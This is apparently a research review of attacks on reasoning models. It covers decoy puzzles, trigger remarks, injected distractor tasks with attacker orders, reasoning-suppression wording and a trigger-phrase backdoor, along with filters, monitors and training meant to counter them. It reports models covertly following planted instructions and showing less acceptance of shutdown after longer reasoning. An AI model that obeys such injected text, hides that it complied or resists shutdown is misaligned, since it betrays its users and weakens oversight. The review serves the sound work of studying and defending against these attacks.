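Newer models use more reasoning tokens on decoy problems. On FreshQA, o3-mini (January 2025) used about 2,180 tokens under attack and GPT-5 (August 2025) used about 3,600. Claude 3.7 (February 2025) used 1,710, and Fable 5 (June 2026) used 3,900, or 2.3 times as many. This comparison doesn't measure whether Fable 5's answers got worse.

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tested OVERTHINK decoys on other recent models. Claude 4.5 averaged 10,754 tokens in response, compared with 401 for short factual questions. GPT-5 averaged 11,301 and Gemini 3 averaged 5,415. The paper didn't score the answers either, so the evidence that newer models still waste tokens is much stronger than the evidence about their judgment.

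### How a defence can turn cost into error

Three commercial or open-source prompt-injection detectors failed to flag the decoys, probably because a maths puzzle contains nothing obviously harmful. Kumar and colleagues then used MuSR to test two defences that change the retrieved text before the model reads it. One used GPT-4o to keep only the parts relevant to the question, and the other paraphrased everything.

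| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning, compared with no attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1× | 60% |
| None | Context-agnostic | 6× | 100% |
| Filtering | Context-agnostic | 6× | 0% |
| Filtering | Context-aware | 0.8× | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-agnostic | 0.5× | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-aware | 1.5× | 40% |

Filtering stopped the context-aware decoy from wasting tokens but halved accuracy. Kumar and colleagues give the accuracy after filtering as 40% in their text and 30% in their table. They describe the loss as roughly 50%, which fits the table better.

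For example, suppose a shop's web page lists a refund deadline, and an attacker rewrites the page so that the deadline appears only as part of a scheduling puzzle. Without a filter, the agent finds the deadline by solving the puzzle, which takes far more reasoning. With a filter, the deadline is removed along with the puzzle, so the agent may guess and get it wrong. Context-aware decoys exploit this deliberately, so the attacker can benefit whether or not there is a filter. However, an attacker who can rewrite the page could also just change the deadline.

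With the context-agnostic decoy, accuracy fell to zero while the amount of reasoning stayed high. The answers were entirely about the decoy, seemingly because the filter had deleted the story and kept the decoy puzzle.

These figures may not be reliable. Accuracy was higher with an undefended attack than with no attack, which is hard to explain except by a very small sample or a mistake. The filter was also not tested on clean text, so we can't tell how many errors come from the decoy and how many the filter would cause anyway.

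Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) ran that missing comparison on their own attack in *OTora*, using a shopping agent and 50 tasks. A moderately strict relevance filter cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 48%, but it also cut the agent's accuracy on clean pages from 95% to 64%. The strictest setting lowered that accuracy to 41%.

They also tried a monitor that stops the agent when one step uses far more reasoning than usual. With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time. The monitor also wrongly stopped 28% of ordinary tasks, so it limits wasted computation by making the agent less available. Kumar and colleagues suggest deciding how much reasoning to allow from the user's question alone, since the attacker can't edit it.

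### Four related attacks

Other attacks also lengthen reasoning, but the attacker's goals and requirements differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *ThinkTrap* to overload a model provider's servers, while ReasoningBomb is mainly meant to raise the provider's costs. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer by adding a short string to the question.

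| Attack | Access needed | Goal | Increase | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTora | Text the agent reads; works best with the model's internals | Slow down an agent | About 10× on open models | No clear change |
| ThinkTrap | Repeated queries to the service | Overload the service | Up to a 4,096-token limit | Not measured |
| ReasoningBomb | An ordinary account, plus open models for training | Raise costs and slow the service | 6–7× typical questions | Not measured |
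| Excessive Reasoning Attack | The model's internals | Raise costs and slow the service | 3–9× | Similar or better |

OTora comes closest to attacking an agent's judgment. Its first stage tricks the agent into opening the attacker's page. The page contains a decoy and instructions to reason at length, which stay in the agent's history and affect every later step. On an agent running LLaMA-3.1-70B, the time per shopping task rose from 30 to 325 seconds, but accuracy went from 95% to 96%. With 50 tasks, the confidence intervals span more than ten points, so a modest loss of accuracy is still possible. The models were also fairly old for a 2026 paper. The newest, GPT-OSS-120B, was from August 2025.

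Li and colleagues point out that keeping the agent on task helps the attack, because a wrong action may trigger a safeguard that stops the agent and ends its resource use.

In ThinkTrap, the attacker sends the whole prompt, and no user is waiting for the answer. The attack searches for 20-token prompts that produce very long outputs, using only the length of each output as feedback. On a private server, ten of these prompts per minute eventually exhausted the memory, and many requests failed or timed out. Output limits didn't help much until they were lowered to 128 tokens, which is too few for most useful answers. A scheduler that made long requests take turns protected the service from a single attacker but also delayed legitimate users' long tasks.

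For ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-looking puzzles. Prompts averaging 60 tokens produced about 17,000 tokens of output. In a simulated service with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response, these puzzles made up 10% of requests but used 64.3% of the computing time. The number of ordinary requests completed per minute fell by half, which delayed other users.

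The Excessive Reasoning Attack gives the clearest evidence that longer reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. Si and colleagues chose a ten-token suffix that made the model more likely to start new lines of thought and less likely to stop. On 50 school maths problems, the suffix increased a small LLaMA-based model's reasoning from 574 to 1,914 tokens and its accuracy from 70% to 92%. With a random suffix of the same length, accuracy was 76% and the model did no extra reasoning, so the gain probably came from the longer reasoning. Unlike a decoy, this attack makes the model reason longer about the user's own problem, which can help a weak model.

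These results also clarify the comparison in which Kumar and colleagues mark four rival attacks as failing to preserve accuracy. The ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb papers did not test whether their attacks preserved accuracy, and the Excessive Reasoning Attack mostly improved it. In their own test on o1, Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb cut accuracy from 100% to 80%, but it increased reasoning by a factor of only 1.12, so exhaustion is an unlikely cause.

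### When longer reasoning does more than raise the bill

Inflated reasoning on its own mainly raises the cost of running the model. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the harm as longer reasoning and higher computing costs. Most models can solve a decoy problem and then answer the user's question, provided their token limit is high enough for both.

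A token limit can stop a model before it finishes reasoning. On murder mysteries, o1 normally used about 1,300 reasoning tokens, but it used 7,700 under attack. A 5,000-token limit would rarely affect ordinary users, yet it could cut off an attacked model before it identified the murderer. A deadline can do similar damage if the right answer arrives too late, as can a filter that removes facts the model needs.

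The attacker's goal may also affect accuracy. When Li and colleagues optimised OTora only for longer reasoning, accuracy was 90%, compared with 96% when they also rewarded correct answers and consistent results. A difference of about three tasks in 50 is weak evidence, but it suggests that the accuracy in these studies is partly due to attackers choosing to preserve it.

Overthinking can also change how an agent behaves. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier work in which software agents relied on imagined results instead of checking real ones, and then stalled, acted rashly or gave up early. Some planted text leads models to wrong answers without a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. CatAttack, for example, uses irrelevant remarks about things like cats.

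## When extra reasoning leads to wrong answers

Decoy problems mostly leave a model's answers intact, and the Excessive Reasoning Attack even improved a weak model's answers. But even without an attacker, a model sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer on a question it gets right with very little reasoning. An attacker who could cause this in an agent would worsen its judgment as well as raise its owner's costs.

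### Easy questions that go wrong with more thought

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to bring out this effect and ran them on nine models from 2025. "Inverse scaling" means that performance falls as a resource increases, in this case the number of reasoning tokens.

In the simplest tasks, the model reads about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and must say how many there are. The answer is always two. The researchers inserted one to five irrelevant items between the description and the question, either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. In a harder task, the model predicts a student's grade from data on study hours, sleep and stress. The hardest task is a set of 200 logic puzzles in which the model uses clues to work out who sits where and owns what.

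Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In one, they told the model how much to think, using token budgets or a low, medium or high setting. In the other, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length. The table shows what happened to three of the models as their reasoning grew longer.

| Task | Reasoning length | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
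|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, irrelevant maths | Set by researchers | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No comparable fall |
| Counting, irrelevant maths | Left to the model | Similar fall | Weak fall | 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, irrelevant code | Set by researchers | Nearly 100% to about 80% | Improved | No significant change |
| Logic puzzles | Set by researchers | Rose, fell, then recovered | Mostly noisy | Fell |
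| Logic puzzles | Left to the model | Fell | Fell | Fell |

DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most dramatic figure, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning causes errors. The figure comes from comparing long and short answers to the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain it. But a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, and R1 showed no fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Opus 4's smaller loss is more convincing because it appeared both with and without a set budget. Even then, telling a model to think very hard about a trivial question may suggest that the question has a catch.

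Token limits don't explain the failures on the logic puzzles. The largest puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve without false starts, and the models had 16,000 for reasoning and another 10,000 for output.

In their reasoning on the counting tasks, models would consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant material. On the grades task, study hours predict real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

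In another version, the researchers worded trivial counting questions to resemble famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox. Here, adding irrelevant text tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because it made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. Without it, the model would try to apply a complicated solution it had memorised.

Longer reasoning also did not hurt performance on the standard arithmetic benchmarks MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC. GSM-IC is a useful check because its school maths problems contain irrelevant information, as the counting tasks do. Gema and colleagues had to design new tasks to find the effect, so their results show that it exists but not how often an agent would encounter it in ordinary work.

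The models also answered 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. Most sets showed flat or noisy trends as reasoning got longer. The paper highlights one exception, a set about being shut down. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the wrong answer may still comply when someone actually shuts it down.

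### Ordinary tasks and newer models

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, used less artificial tasks. The researchers ran models from 2025 at least 30 times on each science question or software task, then split the runs at the median length for that question or task. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

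To measure consistency, they divided error into bias², which comes from making the same mistake each time, and variance, which comes from making different ones:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

An incoherence score of 0 means every error is the same, and 1 means the errors are all scattered. An inbox assistant with a high score might delete an email from the bank in one run and keep it in the next, which users would find hard to anticipate. Combining several runs can correct scattered errors, and Hägele and colleagues found that this reduced incoherence.

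In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant documents, unrelated chats or text resembling the question to 11 benchmarks. On a customer service benchmark in which models use tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8% to 40.0% with an unrelated chat and to 25.2% with text resembling the question. With this noise added, accuracy also fell as the models reasoned for longer. Giving a model tools and several steps raised accuracy on clean inputs but lowered it on noisy ones, partly because the model mistook distractors for evidence and carried the resulting errors into later steps.

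Those models also date from 2025. Studies that vary reasoning effort on newer models use different tasks, and their results point both ways:

- *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared low and high effort on 200 questions. A model called Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini's loss is 15 questions, which is probably more than chance but comes from a model that was failing most of the test anyway.
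- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found that Fable 5 was no more accurate on a visual test when it spent 31 times as much per item. GPT-5.5 rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers to nine out of 85.
- *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models as agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Every model failed some tasks at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest, although higher effort often solved more tasks overall.

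A model that attempts the same Terminal-Bench tasks twice at the same effort will usually fail a few on the second attempt that it solved on the first. We would need to know how many tasks each model loses this way before blaming the extra effort for the Terminal-Bench result.

More reasoning often helps recent models, sometimes makes no difference and occasionally makes them worse. It isn't easy for anyone, including an attacker, to tell in advance which will happen. Making an agent think for longer won't reliably produce bad decisions unless the attacker also gives it something misleading to think about.

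### Short remarks that raise error rates

CatAttack tries to make a model answer a maths problem wrongly by adding a single sentence to it. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for short remarks, which they call triggers, that would work on any maths problem. A trigger does not change the problem, and a person would ignore it.

Reasoning models are slow and expensive to attack directly, so the search used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning. For each problem, GPT-4o proposed text to add, V3 answered the altered problem, and a judge model checked the result against the correct answer. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. This produced wrong answers on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved, and 114 of those altered problems also led DeepSeek-R1 to a wrong answer. Human reviewers then found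 that only about 60% of the alterations had kept the problem's meaning.

From the remaining triggers, Rajeev and colleagues picked three that didn't depend on the problem: a piece of general financial advice, a fact about cats and a question hinting at a wrong answer. They tried each one on 225 new problems. They report that R1's error rate rose from its usual 1.5% to 4.5% under attack, while the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose 2.83-fold, to 8.0%.

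Those headline figures count a success if *any* of the three triggers produces an error, so the attack gets three chances. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of an error on each run, three independent runs without a trigger will contain at least one error 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model. Errors cluster on the hardest problems, so the actual rates for three such runs would probably be lower. Still, the threefold increase needs a comparison with three runs without triggers, which the paper doesn't give.

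The results for single triggers are a fairer guide. On R1, the three triggers multiplied errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. The trigger that made no difference (1.0) appears to be the fact about cats, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Doubling a 1.5% error rate on 225 problems adds about three mistakes per run, although the researchers averaged over six runs.

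The triggers also lengthened some answers. R1's response was more than 1.5 times its normal length in 28% of cases and more than four times in 4.8%. For o1, the figures were 26.4% and 1.3%. Answer length varies from run to run, so some of these answers would have been long without a trigger.

In one example, a geometry problem, R1 found the correct length of 61 in 2,346 tokens. With a hint that the answer might be around 175, it used 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. The reasoning was seven times as long, but the extra length may have been a result of the false hint rather than the cause of the error. R1 kept trying to reconcile the hint with its own working and eventually abandoned the working.

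### Planting a task that competes with the user's

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, planted whole tasks instead of remarks. Unlike OVERTHINK's decoys, which leave the user's question answerable, these distractors are designed to conflict with it, so the model can't satisfy both.

The attacker can add text to the user's prompt but can't see the model's internals or the operator's instructions. The added text has two parts, a task to solve and an order that serves the attacker. For example, if a model is grading two essays, the added text might ask it to solve a hard maths problem and then favour one essay. An attack succeeds if the model gets the original task right without the added text and wrong with it.

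Zhang and colleagues used five types of distractor: competition maths, competitive programming, logic puzzles, completing a sequence of brackets, and simple arithmetic. They tested these on six models and five benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), maths (MATH-500), following instructions (IFEval), calling software tools (BFCL V3) and judging other models' answers (JudgeLM). As a rough matched control, they also ran four ordinary prompt injections, which give the instruction without a task to solve, and reported the average of the four.

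On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% on clean prompts and under 1% with every type of distractor. It also scored under 1% with the simple injections, while using 542 tokens per question instead of its usual 941, so extra reasoning does not explain those failures.

A score under 1% is also much too low for a confused model, since random guesses on a four-option test would be right about a quarter of the time. The injected text contained an instruction to always choose one particular wrong option, and an automated check detected signs of the planted instructions in all of R1's answers to the simple injections. R1's obedience to those instructions is enough to explain the score, without exhaustion.

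The drop in accuracy also depended on where the distractor appeared in the prompt. Across the experiments, accuracy fell by an average of 60.4% with distractors at the end, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. Models seem to give extra weight to the last instruction in the prompt, which is again consistent with their following the distractors' instructions.

A user who can't see the reasoning may not notice the distraction, and would find only a plausible wrong answer. In 75% of the cases where R1 followed a distractor, its reasoning carried out the planted task but its final answer didn't mention it, which Zhang and colleagues call covert compliance. The figure for Claude 3.7 was 30%.

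### Where demanding tasks do more damage

Tool use gives a different picture. The table shows accuracy on BFCL V3, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

| Model | Clean | Simple injection | Arithmetic distractor | Coding distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.3% (322) | 53.4% (364) | 53.7% (421) | 53.5% (372) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% (347) | 46.2% (533) | 38.4% (1,086) | 9.2% (3,994) |
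| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 32.9% (347) | 33.8% (343) | 27.3% (919) | 20.2% (3,837) |
| Qwen-3-4B | 56.4% (391) | 56.6% (332) | 52.7% (418) | 40.2% (2,131) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 55.6% (402) | 55.4% (330) | 43.6% (624) | 36.3% (2,191) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 28.0% (1,434) | 21.9% (626) | 20.1% (3,268) | 20.1% (3,150) |

R1 loses less than four points to simple injections but about 41 to coding problems, which also make its responses more than ten times as long. DeepSeek-Llama-8B and both Qwen models follow the same pattern with smaller losses. Neither kind of injection affects Claude 3.7 much. Phi-4-reasoning-mini loses most of its points to simple injections, so demanding tasks lower its score only a little further.

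For four of the six models, then, an order to misbehave doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, and something about the planted task also matters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that difficulty isn't the main factor, since simple arithmetic also lowers accuracy severely on some benchmarks. On this benchmark, though, harder distractors generally lower it more. R1 scored 44.2% with brackets as the distractor, 22.3% with competition maths and 19.6% with logic puzzles, and its accuracy mostly falls as its token use rises.

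This is the study's best evidence for exhaustion, but it has large gaps. A coding problem is longer than a simple injection, and it requires a program when the user needs a tool call. An agent that writes the program has failed the user's task even if it had plenty of capacity for both. Because the distractors conflict with the user's task by design, the scores can't separate an agent that chose the wrong task from one that became worse at the right one. A better control would plant the same coding problem with its solution attached, which would keep the text and the conflict the same and remove only the work of solving it.

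The automated checks for distraction are inconclusive. They flagged 92.9% of R1's final answers under the coding attack, compared with 47.9% under simple injections, which suggests that R1 was mostly working on the attacker's task. For DeepSeek-Llama-8B, they flagged fewer than 1% of answers, although accuracy fell by more than 12 points. They also flagged only about 2% of either model's reasoning, which is hard to believe when the responses had grown more than tenfold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distraction requires more robust methods.

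On the maths benchmark, the pattern reverses. Qwen-3-4B's score fell from 93.4% to 6.0% with simple injections, but only to 55.4% with coding problems. The checks flagged 97% of its answers with simple injections and 19% with coding problems. The long coding problems seem to have made the attacker's instruction less effective here, so adding more work can weaken an attack.

Some models may have run out of tokens before answering. Under the coding attack on IFEval, DeepSeek-Llama-8B's responses averaged 28,718 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many probably stopped before reaching an answer. The BFCL averages are much lower, but a few runs could still have hit a limit.

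The paper also argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to train reasoning models, makes them easier to distract. But its own table shows the opposite. The model with this training scored 12.4% on maths with an arithmetic distractor, and the one without it scored 9.8%. The column labels may be swapped, but until someone confirms that, the claim has little support.

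### Training models to ignore planted tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tried to train the weakness out of four smaller models. They inserted distractors into ordinary prompts and collected answers from three stronger models. They kept 5,100 good answers for the smaller models to imitate, and 1,500 pairs of one good and one distracted answer to teach them to prefer the good one.

Nearly all of the improvement came from imitation, and preference training alone had almost no effect. On Qwen-3-8B, imitation followed by preference training raised average accuracy under attack by 53 points on MMLU-Redux, from about 4% to 58%, and by 48 points on maths. For tool use, accuracy under attack rose from 31.5% to 51.1%, while accuracy on clean prompts fell from 55.6% to 53.4%. The attack would therefore lower a trained agent's tool-use accuracy by only about 2 points.

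Other models gained less. DeepSeek-Llama-8B improved by about 9 points on MMLU-Redux and 3 on tool use, but got slightly worse at judging answers. The paper's summary reports that it gained 39.9 points on IFEval, but the detailed results, which range from 16.5% to 22.0%, imply a gain of only two or three points.

The tests used three of the distractor types from training, always in the middle of the prompt. An attacker could switch to a new type of task or search for wording that still works on the trained model. Even so, the results suggest that much of the damage is avoidable, because the trained Qwen model recovered without a larger budget once it stopped working on the attacker's problem.

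### Obeying, fixating and second-guessing

A model that reasons for a long time and then answers incorrectly may have followed the wrong instruction, focused on an irrelevant detail, or abandoned a correct answer. These failures look alike in a usage log but need different fixes.

A model that obeys an attacker makes the errors the attacker asked for, as R1 did on MMLU-Redux. Limiting R1's reasoning wouldn't help, because it was already reasoning less than usual. The remedy is to make the model better at distinguishing its user's instructions from everyone else's.

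A fixated model gives an irrelevant detail too much weight, without having accepted a new instruction. Opus 4's shift from study hours to sleep and stress is an example, since nobody told it to consider sleep. *SLMJury* (2026) found something similar in small models that mark maths answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set fell from 96.0% with an almost immediate verdict to 85.5% with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The new errors were mostly on work with some plausible steps and a wrong final answer, where the model followed the student's reasoning instead of checking it. But another small model gained 23 points from longer reasoning on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

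Fixation can also make a model less likely to follow standing rules. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention models paid to the instructions in a prompt, and found that step-by-step reasoning often reduced it. Using reasoning only where it was likely to help recovered much of the lost performance. An inbox assistant could fail this way after deliberating at length about which emails count as newsletters. The rule about asking first would still be in its context, but the assistant would pay less attention to it.

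In the third kind of failure, the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites earlier observations of models that reached the correct answer, rejected it while checking and followed a longer, incorrect path. Gema and colleagues saw related behaviour in the logic puzzles, where models worked steadily through the clues in their shortest solutions but repeatedly questioned earlier deductions in their longest ones.

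A simple calculation shows why checking can help in one case and hurt in another. Suppose each round turns a right answer wrong with probability *a* and a wrong answer right with probability *b*. If accuracy is *p* before a round, it is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* afterwards, and over many rounds it approaches *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 2% and *b* = 10%, the limit is about 83%, so a model that starts at 70% improves and one that starts at 100% gets worse. This is roughly the contrast between the weak model that gained from the Excessive Reasoning Attack and Opus 4 on the counting task. An attacker can do harm by raising *a*, which means giving the model reasons to doubt its right answers.

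Researchers disagree about why accuracy declines when models reason for longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy rises and then falls with length because small errors accumulate from step to step. The paper instead proposes that the errors come from limits on the model's attention. It also cites a finding that wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than right ones. The researchers who found this blamed models for dropping promising ideas too soon, so a long chain of reasoning can fail because it doesn't explore any idea deeply enough.

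We can test for second-guessing by stopping a model at several stages of its reasoning and asking for its answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models this way and found final accuracy 5.6 to 13.4 points below the highest accuracy measured along the way. The true loss is probably smaller, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. Most later steps changed nothing, so the models weren't steadily getting worse, but the extra steps gave them more chances to make a harmful change when they had little left to gain.

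Extra reasoning seems especially likely to cause errors on questions with no definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics*, a 2026 study, tested models on questions that the available information couldn't settle. Models that answered directly recognised this 77.1% of the time, but that rate fell with each instruction to reason for longer, to 62.1%. On control questions that did have an answer, accuracy stayed within about two points of 83.7%. An agent that lacks the information to settle a question should ask its user, but after long deliberation it may wrongly conclude that it knows enough to act.

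Zhang and colleagues didn't stop their models partway through, so we don't know whether R1 had worked out the right tool call before it turned to the attacker's coding problem. If it had, an earlier stop might have produced the correct answer, but if it started with the coding problem, the same stop would have left it with no answer.

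## Reasoning that is cut short

Stopping a model early sometimes keeps it from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but more often it lowers accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports how R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, did on hard science questions with different token budgets. It got 41.4% right with 2,000 tokens, 54.8% with 8,000, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. Accuracy with the largest budget was 2.5 points below the peak, compared with 14.2 points below for the smallest.

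A model also needs reasoning to resist manipulation. Suppose an email claims that the inbox assistant's user has already approved a deletion. The assistant has to remember the rule about asking first, notice that the claim came from the email and not from the user, and conclude that the claim doesn't count as approval. If it has to act at once, it may skip these steps and believe the email.

### More reasoning, fewer successful attacks

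Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured this effect on two 2024 OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They asked the models for different amounts of reasoning and did no extra training against the attacks.

Their simplest tasks were maths problems. Each prompt contained a marked block of text and an instruction to ignore it. The attacker wrote the block and tried to make the model answer with 42, with the right answer plus one, or with seven times the right answer. They relied heavily on these tasks because anyone can check whether such an attack worked.

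They tried several kinds of attack. A many-shot attack filled the block with examples that all followed the attacker's pattern. Another used an attacking language model that had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. A third, which needs access to the target model's internals, optimised the numbers that represent tokens instead of choosing words.

Longer and more persistent attacks succeeded more often. But for an attack of a given strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In some cases it rose first, because a model that reasoned very little couldn't work out seven times the right answer, which was what the attacker had told it to give.

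In the task closest to an agent's work, the model received a question and a web page containing the answer. The attacker added instructions to the page telling the model to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five effort levels they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between barely differed.

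Later studies found the same pattern in other models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, capped the reasoning of open models at 100 to 16,000 tokens and forced an answer at the cap. If a model finished early, they prompted it to continue. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The prompt told the model not to follow such instructions, so the extra reasoning seems to have helped it apply a rule it already had.

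In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 48 small browser tasks, such as comparing two numbers and clicking the right button. On the poisoned pages, an outsider's comment either stated a false result or gave one of the numbers or symbols a false meaning.

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning tokens | Correct on clean pages | Correct on poisoned pages |
|---|---|---|---|
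| None | 0 | 91.7% | 54.2% |
| Low | 30 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Medium | 37 | 100% | 91.7% |
| High | 42 | 100% | 92.7% |

Turning off low-effort reasoning lowered scores by about 8 points on clean pages and 29 on poisoned ones. A company that tested the cheaper no-reasoning setting only on clean pages would badly underestimate the damage. The tasks needed very little reasoning, though, so these results are better evidence of what happens when an agent has no reasoning than when it loses part of a long chain.

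### Where more reasoning doesn't help

Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. In one test, the AI attacker started with a harmful request and could rephrase it freely. It usually removed the obvious harmful intent, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning by the target model.

The model may have answered acceptably in some of these successful attacks. In one case, it gave a general overview when asked how people had got away with plagiarism in the past. The automated grader counted this as a violation, but Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in the answer. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't settle a case that the rule leaves open. For example, if the inbox assistant must ask before deleting email, it may still be unclear whether archiving counts as deleting.

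Newer evidence on harmful requests is similar. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared models with thinking turned on and off, and 70–97% of prompts got the same decision either way. No model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Thinking mostly made models either more or less willing to comply with both kinds of request.

Altered images are another exception. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attacks on images in the OpenAI experiments still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning, down from 46% initially. They argue that a model must first perceive the altered image well enough to follow instructions about it. In their own tests, an open model gained little from longer reasoning until they trained its vision component on attacked images.

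Tool use can reverse the trend. Wu and colleagues let models write simulated tool calls while reasoning about inputs that contained planted instructions. One model, Phi-4-reason, always avoided unsafe calls with 100 tokens, but did so only about 87% of the time with 8,000. If each step carries an independent risk *p* of a bad call, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which grows with *n*, and a sensible final answer doesn't undo a call the agent has already made.

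### Persuading a model to think less

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to reduce that reasoning, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "think less" attack. They added wording that discourages reasoning, found by human testers, to a many-shot attack with 64 examples, and compared the result with an ordinary many-shot attack at the same requested effort.

The new version of the attack worked much better on o1-mini and also greatly reduced that model's reasoning. On o1-preview, it had less effect on both the attack's success and the amount of reasoning. This pattern suggests that the lost reasoning caused at least some of the extra failures. But the two versions were worded differently, so the new one may also have been more persuasive in other ways. A better control would use the same wording and make o1-mini reason for its usual length.

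A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, though many easy tasks need very little. It would also miss most of the other attacks in the study, which increased the amount of reasoning or left it about the same.

### Why the longest runs were easier to attack

Zaremba and colleagues also found something that seems to contradict their main result. At every requested effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in runs of median length. They call this "nerd sniping", after a joke about distracting clever people with interesting problems. They suggest that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker might cause this deliberately.

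The two findings are compatible. Raising the effort setting changes how much a model reasons about the same attacks, whereas sorting runs by length puts different attacks into different groups.

Suppose 90 of 100 pages contain a clumsy attack and 10 contain a confusing one. At low effort, the clumsy attacks succeed 30% of the time and the confusing ones 60%, for 33 successes in total. At high effort, the rates fall to 2% and 30%, for about 5 successes. If the confusing pages also take the longest to think about, attacks at high effort will succeed in 30% of the longest runs but only 2% of runs of median length, even though extra reasoning helped against both kinds of attack.

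*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found this kind of sorting effect in two small models, without an attacker. After about 2,000 tokens, accuracy fell among the runs still in progress. But the runs that kept going from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens became more accurate, by 8.5 points in one model and 20.0 in the other. The average fell because the runs that finished and dropped out of the comparison were more accurate.

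Token limits also made long reasoning look worse than it was. Many of the longest runs were wrong because a limit had stopped them. Across all runs, accuracy fell by about 9 points for every extra 512 tokens. Among runs that ended naturally, it fell by only 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in the other.

An unusually long run is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but cutting it short could make the answer worse. Deliberate nerd sniping is still mostly a hypothesis. The AI attacker sometimes found distractions that used up a lot of reasoning, but the study doesn't measure how much damage that reasoning did.

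### Inputs that skip or end the reasoning

The largest measured losses from skipped reasoning occur in models that an attacker has tampered with. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BoT*, fine-tuned open models on about 400 examples. Half paired a trigger phrase with a direct answer, and the rest kept the normal reasoning. The models then reasoned as usual unless the trigger appeared.

With the trigger, the average response from a small DeepSeek-R1 model shrank from 1,487 tokens to 18. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 93.0% to 25.0%. The relative loss of accuracy was 3.2% on the easiest problems and 82.7% on the hardest.

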